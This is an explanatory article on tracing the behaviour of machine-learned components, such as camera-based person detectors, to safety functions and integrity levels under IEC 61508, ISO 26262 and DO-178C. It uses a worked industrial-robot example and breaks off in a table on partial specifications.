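# Tracing the behaviour of machine-learned components to safety functions and integrity levels

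## Safety functions, integrity levels and learned components

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly, at the right moment, to keep people from harm. Examples include a switch that stops a saw when someone lifts the guard and the anti-lock brake controller of a car. Engineers in this field expect traceability, meaning documented links that run in both directions, from a hazard to the protective action against it, to the requirement that specifies the action, to the code or circuit that implements it, and to the test that shows it works. An assessor should be able to follow these links from a line of code to the reason it is there.

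A learned component is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour comes from data rather than from a programmer. Manufacturers want such components in machines, vehicles and aircraft because they can do things that nobody has managed to write down as rules, such as recognising a person in a camera image. Their behaviour is hard to trace to safety functions and integrity levels because the rules they learn may not match human concepts, engineers measure their correctness as a rate, and nothing visible in them shows which situations nobody thought of. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes a gap between the methods that produce an AI algorithm and those that conventional safety standards recommend. Developers will have to close this gap with other kinds of safety argument.

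### Hazards, safety functions and integrity

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that the harm occurs with its severity. Both definitions come from a guide shared by the international standards bodies, and IET also uses them. Only some ways of reducing risk involve functional safety. For example, an electric motor that might overheat can have insulation that withstands the heat or a thermal sensor that cuts the current in time. The insulation is passive, but the sensor involves functional safety because the motor is protected only if the sensor and its circuit respond correctly.

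A safety function is an action that a system takes to reach or keep a safe state. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the base standard for these functions, IEC 61508, and standards for machinery, process plants and other sectors build on it. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, uses the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. Two separate analyses determine what protection is needed.

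Hazard analysis identifies what a safety function must do. For a machine with a covered blade, it might find that the cover must not rise more than 5 mm before the brake acts, and that the blade must stop within one second. Risk assessment then determines how confident everyone must be that the function will work, based on how severe the injury could be (from a bruise to an amputation) and how often someone lifts the cover (from many times a day to less than once a month). The finished requirement includes both results. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and this function must reach SIL 2.

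A safety integrity level (SIL) is a degree of confidence that a safety function will work when needed. IEC 61508 defines four levels, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. IEC (2022), a later overview, gives the example of an unprotected process that would kill one person about every ten years. A SIL 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would reduce the frequency to about one death every 800 years, without making the accident itself less severe.

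The integrity level applies to the whole safety function. For the blade, the function includes the interlock switch, the circuit, the contactors, the motor and the brake. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 2 sensor" can only mean a sensor suitable for use in a SIL 2 function.

### The required failure rates

The standard sets a target for each level, in a unit that depends on how often the function has to act. *Control systems*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, sets the threshold at once a year. A function that has to act less often works in low-demand mode, and its target is a probability of failure each time it has to act. For a function that has to act more often, or continuously, the target is a number of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect. The table gives the hourly targets from the 2010 edition, as reproduced in *IEC 61508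 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, along with the same figures converted to years of continuous operation.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

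The lower limit for SIL 4, one failure in a billion hours, is meant to be the lowest failure rate anyone can claim for a single system. The standard has no SIL 0 because it does not cover functions that need less than SIL 1.

A failure rate is easier to picture as the chance of a dangerous failure during a machine's life. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). A machine that runs 4,000 hours a year for 20 years accumulates 80,000 hours. At 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, the chance that its safety function fails dangerously at least once in that time is about 8 per cent. At 10⁻⁷ it is 0.8 per cent.

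### Random and systematic failures

Hardware parts wear out as contacts weld shut and capacitors age. Nobody can say which unit will fail next, but over thousands of units the failure rate is steady enough to measure. IEC 61508 calls these random hardware failures, and they are the ones engineers check against the hourly targets by calculation. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* describes the usual procedure, which is to add up the failure rates of all the parts in the function's chain and check that the sum stays under the limit for the level.

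A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or maintenance instructions, and it happens whenever the conditions that expose the mistake recur. A second unit of the same design offers no protection, because it contains the same mistake. According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, and the growing importance of systematic failures in complex systems led to the idea of integrity levels.

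HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is usually cited as evidence for the importance of specification. Its analysis, which dates from 1995, sorted 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery by the phase in which the main cause arose. Specification accounted for 44 per cent, design and implementation for 15, and installation and commissioning for 6, so roughly two thirds of the causes were in place before the system went into operation. Changes after commissioning accounted for another 20 per cent, and operation and maintenance for the remaining 15. Thirty-four cases are too few to support exact percentages, and all of them predate learned components. Still, the share due to specification is hard to dismiss, and it is directly relevant to learned components because a full specification for them is hard to write.

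Software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 counts every software failure as systematic and assigns no failure rate to code. Instead, it requires systematic capability, a grade for how suitable an element is for use in a function at a given SIL. Ladkin (2020) calls this a "non-numerical quality" in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a contribution to a mailing list of safety engineers. Developers earn the grade by following prescribed methods. The software part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets out techniques for avoiding and controlling faults, and the requirements become stricter as the capability needed increases. Typical techniques include coding rules, design reviews, static analysis and tests at the boundaries of each input range.

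"SIL 2 software" is therefore shorthand. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, which reprints an answer from IEC, explains it as software whose developers used techniques good enough to meet the systematic part of a particular SIL 2 function.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee draft for a third edition, accepts that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. It nevertheless allows developers to claim that a function meets its numerical target once they have fulfilled all the requirements. For software, that claim therefore rests on experience and judgement about which methods keep mistakes out. The experience comes from code or circuitry whose rules people wrote from a specification, and how much of it applies to rules learned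 from data is an open question.

According to the answer that Omron reprints, engineers do not widely accept conventional reliability analysis for systematic behaviour, which includes software failure. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* calls it a plain mistake to argue that software failures cannot be random because a program that fails on a certain input will always fail on that input. The inputs may well arrive at random, and then the failures do too, at a rate that one can study. This reasoning seems sound, but such a study needs a lot of running time, and few systems ever come near the hours that the upper levels imply. Ladkin notes that the standard deliberately omits these probabilities and that the subject remains controversial. The dispute matters a good deal for learned components, because an error rate is the main thing their developers have to offer.

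### The equivalents in cars and aircraft

Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, which defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D. The level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous driving situation arises and how well the driver or others could avert the harm. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), which rise from E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic. DO-178C sets out what developers of airborne software must show at each level.

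An ASIL or a DAL does not convert directly into a SIL, because the three schemes assess risk differently. However, they treat software similarly. A higher level requires more demanding methods, more evidence and more independent checking, and none of the schemes assigns a failure rate to code.

### How engineers train a component

To build a detector that finds people in camera images, developers first collect examples, perhaps a hundred thousand pictures from factory floors. As National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes, someone then draws a box around every object of interest in each picture and labels it, here as "person". These boxes and labels are the detector's only definition of a person, so it learns something false when a box is missing or badly placed, or when a label is wrong.

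The detector is usually a neural network. It takes pixel values as input and outputs boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 that it contains a person. The network computes these through a long series of multiplications and additions, using several million adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and at that stage the output is useless.

Training adjusts the weights by means of a loss, a formula that gives a large value for bad answers and a small one for good answers. A common choice for the confidence p works like this: if the region does show a person, the loss is −ln p, and if it does not, the loss is −ln(1 − p). A detector that gives a real person a confidence of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.3. A further term penalises boxes in the wrong place. For each weight w the training program calculates how the loss L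 would change if w changed slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, which the developers choose. The program repeats this update many times over all the examples. Nobody writes a rule such as "a person has two legs". If the finished weights contain anything like that, it is because having it helped to lower the loss on those pictures.

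A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that the detector will work on new pictures, because a network with millions of weights can nearly memorise the examples. Developers therefore set aside some of the labelled pictures before training and use this held-out test set only at the end. The share of people the detector finds in the test set is an estimate of the share it will find in new pictures, provided the new pictures resemble those in the test set.

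After training, developers freeze the component's weights. Some components instead go on learning in operation, and the IET warns that their behaviour can change over time. Safety engineers much prefer frozen components, because the component that passed the tests is the same one that runs in the machine. A frozen detector normally gives the same output for exactly the same picture, so if it misses a person in that picture once, it will miss them again. In the terms of IEC 61508, its misses are therefore systematic failures.

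### A robot that must stop

An industrial robot might move parts between two conveyors inside a fence with one narrow opening. Workers enter several times a shift to clear jams, and the robot must stop when a person comes within 2 m. Its designers require SIL 2 for this function because a crushing injury could be fatal and workers enter often. Since people enter far more than once a year, the hourly target applies, which is fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

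If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and can reach 1.2 m ahead when leaning forward, and the robot needs 0.5 s from detection to standstill, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.0 m away.

Version A uses a laser scanner in the opening, just outside the arm's reach. It sweeps a beam horizontally 20 cm above the floor and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. One written rule determines whether the robot may run. Version B replaces the scanner with a camera that takes 10 pictures a second, and a trained model checks each picture for people. Its advantage is that it can tell a worker from a trolley, whereas version A stops for both. Both versions use the same brakes and the same controller to cut the power.

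The complete trace for version A fits in a small table.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard H1 | The moving arm strikes or crushes a person who comes in to clear a jam |
| Safety function F1 (SIL 2) | When a person comes within 2 m, bring the robot to a standstill within 0.5 s and hold it there |
| Requirement R1 | If the scanner reports any object closer than 2.0 m, or delivers no valid scan, cut drive power and apply the brakes; scanner and controller may use 0.1 s of the 0.5 s |
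| Code C1 | `run_enable = scan_valid and min(distances) >= 2.0` |
| Test T1 | Place a dark rod 70 mm thick at 1.95 m and at 2.05 m, in every direction the scanner covers; the robot must stop in the first case and run in the second |
| Test T2 | Unplug the scanner while the robot is moving; the robot must stop |
| Test T3 | Measure the time to standstill at full speed with the heaviest load; it must not exceed 0.5 s |

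Most of these links are obvious. The link from F1 to R1 needs an argument, because the safety function is defined for a person and the requirement covers any object. The designers have to show that every person within 2 m produces a reading below 2.0 m. They can use the scanner's data sheet to show this if the maker guarantees that the device detects a dark object 70 mm wide anywhere in its plane. An adult's lower leg is wider than that, and anyone who walks in puts a leg through the plane. This argument is short and rests on stated facts, each of which an assessor can challenge.

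The engineers assess integrity separately along the same chain. For the hardware, they add up failure rates. Suppose the scanner contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the contactors and brakes 6 × 10⁻⁸. The sum is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, well within the SIL 2 band. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a summary of the machinery standard, gives the same hourly band for SIL 2 and applies it specifically to random hardware failures. C1 adds nothing to the sum, but it needs the systematic capability that goes with SIL 2, so the developers follow the methods for that grade and keep the records.

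The trace excludes the program that plans the robot's ordinary movements, as long as that program cannot override C1. Under IEC's basic guide, functions that share a system without sufficient independence must all meet the highest integrity level any of them needs. This is a strong reason to keep the safety function small and separate.

The links also work backwards. Suppose a maintenance team wants to fit a cheaper brake that stops the arm in 0.6 s instead of 0.4 s. The brake appears in F1, whose half second no longer holds because the total rises to 0.7 s. The distance rises to 1.6 × 0.7 + 1.2 = 2.32 m. From F1 the team can follow the links to R1, then to the figure 2.0 in C1 and the two rod positions in T1, which covers every place that has to change. In version B the team could correct the distance in the same way, but they could not trace what counts as a person, because no line of code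 states it.

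## What a trace must show, and where it breaks for learned rules

Version B's missing definition of a person illustrates a general argument in the IET's guidance. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. In a conventional system, a traceable link connects the observed behaviour to the safety function and integrity level behind it, even if the specification is incomplete.
2. A learned component may follow rules that do not correspond closely to the way people represent the problem.
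3. Its outputs are probabilistic, and it may not react as expected to every state of its environment.
4. It may therefore be hard to identify a missing use case, meaning a situation that the system will meet but that its specification, data and tests do not cover. It may also be hard to explain why the system behaved as it did.

### The red traffic light

The IET gives the example of a safety function for a car, "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light". This omits cases where a driver may have to pass a red light, such as when the signal is broken or a police officer waves the traffic through. Such a requirement only approximates what people want, and the IET accepts that conventional software will therefore also behave in unexpected ways.

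Suppose a conventionally programmed car waits for twenty minutes at a signal stuck on red. An engineer can look up which condition held the brakes, follow its link to the requirement, and see that the requirement has no exception for broken signals. The trace did not prevent the mistake, but it shows the engineer where to add the exception and which tests to change.

Suppose another car learned to drive from recordings of human drivers. At the broken signal it might wait, or it might creep across because some of the recorded drivers did. It might obey the police officer, although nobody wrote a requirement about police officers, and it might follow the car in front through a working red light. Some of these behaviours are welcome and others could kill someone, but an engineer will find no statement in the weights that separates them.

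The IET adds another reason in its chapter on algorithms. Engineers derive conventional protective requirements from the ways a system can become dangerous. A learned algorithm has no such link, because nobody would allow the dangerous state in normal use, so developers have to work from limits that the behaviour must never cross. This argument is convincing for a component that learns by acting, such as a controller that improves its movements by trial, but weaker for a detector, because the developers of version B can photograph a person standing one metre from a switched-off robot.

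### Three kinds of traceability

Engineers use the word "traceability" for at least three things, and training affects them differently.

| Kind of trace | Question it answers | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Which data, code and settings produced this model? | Survives, if the developers keep the records |
| Requirement to implementation | Which part meets which requirement? | Reaches the learned component as a whole and stops there |
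| Behaviour to safety function | Which requirement made the system act as it did? | Reaches the component's output for that input and stops there |

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and US approaches from the viewpoint of three aerospace companies. It reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to document a model's lineage, the whole path from raw data to deployed model, so that engineers can find the root causes of anomalies. Such records might show that version B's weights came from a data set with 300 mislabelled pictures, but the records alone would not show whether those labels caused a particular miss.

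An incident with the robot shows where the other two traces end. Suppose version B fails to stop and the arm bruises a worker. The log shows that the detector gave the worker a confidence of 0.31, but the controller needed 0.5 to stop the robot. Because the weights are frozen, engineers can run the same picture again and reproduce every multiplication. This gives them a full account of the calculation, but no step in it corresponds to a requirement. In version A, the same search would lead to the figure 2.0 in C1, and from there to R1.

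According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one principle in the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) AI roadmap is that applicants will still have to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements, and that people can understand or oversee them.

### How tracing exposes unwanted code

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, shows most clearly what developers lose with learned rules. It distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a typical trace as just a comment above a piece of code that gives the number of a requirement. Traces are useful because they expose gaps. If a requirement has no code, often someone forgot to implement it, and code without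 a requirement may be unnecessary or may add a function nobody wanted.

In a paper on DO-178C's coverage analyses, Chen explains that every requirement needs tests for both normal and abnormal conditions, and that every test must trace back to a requirement. Developers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests exercise. At DAL A they must reach modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

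Version A's code can serve as a small example if we treat it as airborne software at DAL A. C1 has two conditions, a valid scan and a distance of at least 2.0 m. With the rod at 2.05 m, both are true and the robot runs. With the rod at 1.95 m, only the distance condition fails and the robot stops. When a tester unplugs the scanner, the validity condition fails and the robot stops. T1 and T2 together therefore reach full coverage.

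Now suppose that a programmer once added a shortcut for maintenance and forgot about it:

`run_enable = (scan_valid and min(distances) >= 2.0) or service_mode`

All the tests still pass because none of them switches service mode on. But the coverage analysis reports a condition that no test has shown to affect the outcome. The engineer trying to write the missing test looks for the requirement that calls for this condition, finds none, and deletes the shortcut.

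### Where the link breaks

Version B first becomes hard to trace at the low-level requirements. The high-level requirement, to detect every person within 2 m, is easy to write. A low-level requirement would have to specify which pixel values make up a person, and human categories of this kind are difficult to define. The developers supply labelled pictures instead.

The training procedure then mixes the effects of all those pictures. After K updates a weight has the value

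w_K = w_0 − η · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K)

where w_0 is its random starting value, η is the step size and each g is the derivative of the loss for the examples used in that update. Pictures of standing workers, crouching workers and empty floors all contribute to the same sum. If the developers had written separate requirements for standing and crouching people, they would have to link nearly every weight to both. Such a trace would satisfy a form but tell an assessor nothing.

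Software can instead link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Aravantinos and Diehl consider this feasible but useless, because a reviewer still could not tell what the weight is for. The links also would not survive retraining. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that training can give a different result even on the same data, and that two networks with similar behaviour may differ greatly in structure.

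Without low-level requirements, reviewers cannot identify the parts of an implementation that trace to none. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that developers can no longer use tracing to show that an implementation is complete, or use their ordinary activities to guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour. A learned counterpart of the forgotten service mode might be a tendency to overlook anyone carrying a large box. Because that tendency would be spread across many weights, a reviewer could not find it in a line of code and delete it.

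Structural coverage does not help, because the program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a single picture of an empty floor executes all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Researchers have proposed measures for networks, such as neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that at least one test activates, but a few training pictures can be enough to reach 100 per cent on that too. Stricter versions modelled on the DAL A criterion test whether changes in some neurons affect others, but not whether any requirement called for those effects.

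### How much of the car standard still applies

Salay and colleagues checked which of the 75 software techniques in ISO 26262 suit machine learning. They assumed that developers would use learned components only as individual units, connected by ordinary code. Of the 75 techniques, 34 concern such units, and about 40 per cent of these do not apply to machine learning. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a neural network. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together. Tests at boundary values carry over unchanged, and so does fault injection, since a tester can break connections or change weights at random.

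Fourteen of the 34 techniques no longer apply, though many of these only keep code tidy. The bigger concern is that the highly recommended techniques that still apply belong mostly to the lower ASILs, so developers have the fewest of these techniques where the risk is highest.

A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), explains the losses better than the raw count does. It counts 83 methods (the eight extra ones match the standard's list of coding guidelines) and gives more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. For a human-readable component without a specification, 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods remain. For an unreadable component with a specification, 26 per cent of the verification methods and 97 per cent of the testing methods remain.

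Version B lacks both a full specification and readable rules, so by the same weighting it can keep at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods. These figures depend on two researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and they refer to the standard's 2011 edition. Still, they suggest that readable weights alone would not repair the trace, because reviewers also need a specification to check them against.

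A training set cannot replace that specification. Salay and Czarnecki note that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set lists only some of them. They add that training does not count as verification.

### Substitutes for code and low-level requirements

Aravantinos and Diehl accept that a network has no low-level requirements. They argue that if engineers could break the task down that far, they could program it themselves and would not need a network. They propose looking for whatever plays the role of those requirements in a learned component.

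| Conventional software | Proposed equivalent for a neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | High-level requirements, unchanged |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Handwritten code for the architecture, plus the weight values |
| High-level tests | Validation and test sets, in which some cases will fail |
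| Low-level tests | None |

The second row follows from the definition of a low-level requirement, which in conventional development contains everything a programmer needs to write the code. For a learned component, the data, architecture and configuration likewise contain everything the training software needs to produce the weights.

Aravantinos and Diehl link pictures to a high-level requirement through a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Developers link each picture to a part and each part to the requirement. Linking pictures directly to the requirement would achieve little. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every picture shows a town and would get the same link. With the model, a part with hardly any pictures may indicate a gap in the data, or it may mean that the domain is divided too finely.

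They propose tracing the decisions behind the architecture and the learning configuration, because developers arrive at both by trial and error. Each version links to its predecessor and to a measured score that shows an improvement. They admit that a developer can easily cheat by submitting the final version and claiming it was the first attempt.

The SAFECOMP 2019 conference on computer safety rejected the paper, and its authors published the reviews with it. One reviewer found the work immature. Another objected that links from requirements to training data give no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. This objection seems right, because the developers of version B could link 500 pictures of crouching workers to the correct requirement and still get a detector that misses them. Only tests can show what the network does, but the links are useful when something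 goes wrong because they record what the developers tried to teach it.

Since these early studies of ISO 26262 and DO-178C, standards bodies have taken up the problem. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI and safety, at the end of 2024. For aircraft, a joint European and US working group has been drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standard's first release, then due in mid-2026, would cover only levels C and D because the group had not agreed on guidance for A and B.

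The FAA has approved a method of compliance for one small network, which Collins Aerospace developed to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The company's initial submission described the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. None of this depends on links from weights to requirements. However, the function is at DAL D, and according to Chen, coverage of low-level requirements applies only to levels A to C. The approval therefore does not show how a developer could replace those links at the higher levels.

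### A complete trace to a wrong requirement

Even in a conventional system, a complete trace does not guarantee safety. Version A has a complete trace and passes every test, but its designers assumed that people walk at 1.6 m/s. A worker who runs in at 3 m/s with an arm stretched out needs about 0.27 s to get from the 2 m line to within reach of the robot, which takes 0.5 s to stop, so the robot hits the worker's hand. At that speed, the robot would have to react when the worker is 3 × 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 m away.

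A trace shows that someone implemented a requirement, but not that the requirement was right, and in the HSE's old sample of incidents specification was the largest single cause. In safety argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) make the general point that meeting the requirements establishes a property such as safety only if the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. The links can also be wrong, since people usually write them by hand and a wrong number in a comment looks just like a right one.

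The premise holds, but only for review and repair. After the accident, investigators could trace the figure 2.0 back to the figure 1.6 and correct both, whereas if version B missed a person, they would have only a picture and a low score. Being able to trace the error doesn't show how often each version fails, so a learned detector might lead to fewer injuries than the scanner and still be harder to investigate.

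### Overarching Properties

If tracing is a way to find out whether a product is fit for use, other methods might also work. The FAA has supported work on this idea since a workshop in December 2015. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA report that is not official guidance, explains the three properties that resulted.

- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete when compared with what the people concerned want.
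- **Correctness:** the product does what the record says under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The scanner that allows only for walking speed lacks Intent, though it may well have Correctness. The forgotten service mode is a problem of Innocuity.

Holloway defends the approach with a thought experiment about Quinn, an oracle who is never wrong. If Quinn confirmed that a landing system had all three properties, an official could approve it without knowing how its makers built it, and tracing would be unnecessary. No such oracle exists, so assessors still need insight into the development process, but only as evidence for the properties. For the same reason, the accompanying rules require developers to show that levels of decomposition agree with each other only if they use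 such levels.

It has been harder to settle how assessors should judge the evidence. European case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in the first attempts at evaluation criteria, and the working group turned to explicit arguments for each property. Holloway concedes that nobody has yet shown conclusively that the three properties are sufficient. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a later defence of the properties, rejects the charge that they are too abstract to be practical.

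In a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) test that defence by applying the properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. A neural network in the system uses camera images to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway. Their low-level requirement for the network is that its training data must include every known variation in the input that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks.

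Paul and colleagues have the most difficulty showing innocuity. In conventional code, developers could look for parts that no requirement covers, but the paper notes that developers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the component could fail and require either the component or something downstream to handle each one. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure when its three sources of position data disagree for ten cycles in a row.

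This moves the problem outside the network, where engineers can write and trace ordinary requirements, but does not remove it. If all three sources make the same mistake on a wet runway, they agree and no announcement follows. Paul and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to prove a list of failure conditions complete. Their case for Innocuity thus depends on people thinking of what could go wrong, and those people can overlook the same use cases that the specification, the data and the tests have missed.

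## Why the required behaviour often cannot be written down in full

Version B, the robot with the camera, lacks both a full specification and readable rules. These are separate problems that need different remedies. They are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

| | People can read the implementation | People cannot read the implementation |
|---|---|---|
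| **A complete specification exists** | Version A's scanner, which stops the robot if any object is closer than 2.0 m | A neural network that replaces a table of collision-avoidance advice for aircraft |
| **No complete specification exists** | An airbag controller that opens the airbag above a set acceleration | Version B's camera, which stops the robot if it detects a person |

In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues use an airbag case that Germany's Federal Court decided in 2009 as an example. An airbag must open in an accident and stay shut otherwise. A controller cannot measure "accident", so the designers used acceleration instead. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened, which led to an accident. The program had correctly implemented what its designers specified.

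### Human categories

Soon after ISO 26262 appeared in November 2011, Spanfelner and colleagues at TÜV SÜD and Bosch examined the step from a safety goal to a technical requirement, which always relies on some model of the world. For anti-lock brakes, the model is the physics of the moving car, which is complete enough for engineers to derive a full specification. The airbag's model is oversimplified because it treats a pothole and a collision as the same event. The model for recognising objects is underspecified because engineers know that every scene has a correct classification but have only samples of those classifications.

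The main example is a radar-based emergency brake that should act only when a collision is unavoidable. A drink can or a drain cover may reflect the radar beam much as a car does. A better sensor would remove these mistakes but not the problem. Test engineers use dummy cars that look real to the sensor, although hitting one does no damage.

The brake also has to predict collisions. Using physics alone, it could do this with certainty only a few hundred milliseconds ahead. At 50 km/h a car covers about 4 m in 0.3 s, which leaves little room to brake. For the brake to act earlier, its designers have to make assumptions about tyres, reaction times and what other drivers will do, and some of these will sometimes be wrong.

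The category "pedestrian" is also hard to define because it is a human category. A definition would need conditions that every pedestrian meets (necessary) and that together only pedestrians meet (sufficient). Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that such rules only partly capture human categories and that people also need examples. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is very likely a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair does not fit that description, and neither does someone whose head is behind a road sign.

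This evidence is about how people classify things, and it does not rule out a rule that works in a restricted setting. For example, a factory could require everyone who enters the robot's fenced area to wear a vest with a fixed reflective pattern. Its engineers could then specify the pattern exactly, and the remaining hazard would be someone entering without a vest.

Salay and Czarnecki propose adding a decision gate to ISO 26262 so that developers look for this kind of solution first. Developers would have to use a programmed component wherever one can acceptably meet a safety requirement, and could use machine learning only for the remaining requirements. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which also covers every pedestrian. Version A takes the same approach, and as a result it also stops for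 trolleys. The stricter requirement does not help when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which of them is a person.

### Why examples are not a specification

Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the limits of a training set with a straight line fitted to points from a sine curve. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the line y = x stays within about 0.02 of sin x. Someone who had only points from that range could not tell which function was right, because both fit them closely. At x = 3, however, the line gives 3 and the sine gives 0.14.

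A learned component is in the same position. Any network that handles the examples correctly counts as correct by that standard, even if it violates the safety goal on other inputs. Ordinary module tests do not help much, because they show only that the individual neurons compute correctly, not that the finished network stops the robot for a crouching worker.

Adding more examples narrows the gap only slowly. A greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256^307,200 forms, a number with about 740,000 digits. Almost all of these are noise that no camera will ever record, so a specification would first have to state which pictures matter. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) calls this an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs mathematically.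 Version B therefore lacks both the list of inputs and the correct answer for each, which a full specification would need.

Salay and Czarnecki point out two more practical problems. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them. Conditions may also change after training so that the data no longer represents them, for instance when a factory introduces new work clothes.

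### The semantic gap

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the function people intend and the function they specify. They give three causes: the system's surroundings are complex and unpredictable, the system itself is also complex and unpredictable, and people hand over more and more decisions to it.

The third cause is that people fill in the details of a task as they carry it out. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a drive from York to London. A human driver works out on the way what to do about details such as a blocked lane or a cyclist who wobbles, so nobody had to write these details down while people did the driving. A machine that takes over the drive needs an answer to each of them, and most of the answers have never been made explicit.

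With machine learning, developers can train a function that they cannot specify. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem from deriving a specification to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. That demonstration needs a standard of comparison, which the missing specification would have provided.

Manufacturers can narrow the gap by restricting what the system does, for example by limiting automated driving to certain stretches of motorway, forbidding overtaking, or keeping vehicles inside a mapped district. Each restriction reduces the number of situations that engineers must specify, but also makes the product less useful. The gap can widen again after release as new kinds of vehicle appear and people change their behaviour around automated cars. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti,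 2025) still describes gaps that engineers must close before such systems reach the integrity of conventional ones.

### Partial specifications

If a complete specification is out of reach, developers can still write down part of one. Salay and Czarnecki define a partial specification as a constraint that all inputs and outputs must satisfy, including those that nobody has seen. For a function F and every input I it has the form

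if I meets the precondition, then the pair (I, F(I)) meets the postcondition.

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may allow several. Developers can use the constraints in a partial specification to check their data, guide training, test the finished network and catch impossible outputs in operation.

Invariances are a useful kind of partial requirement. An invariance requires that a given change g to the input must not change the output, so that F(g(I)) = F(I). For example, a detector that finds a person in a picture should still find them when the whole scene moves one pixel to the right. Size limits are another kind. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from a requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away. It turns part of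 this into a rule that no box the network draws may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

These constraints are precise and testable, but they guarantee little. Suppose version B's detector is broken and never reports anyone.

| Partial specification | Does the broken detector satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Necessary condition: anything reported as a person is less than 8 feet tall | Yes, because it reports nothing |
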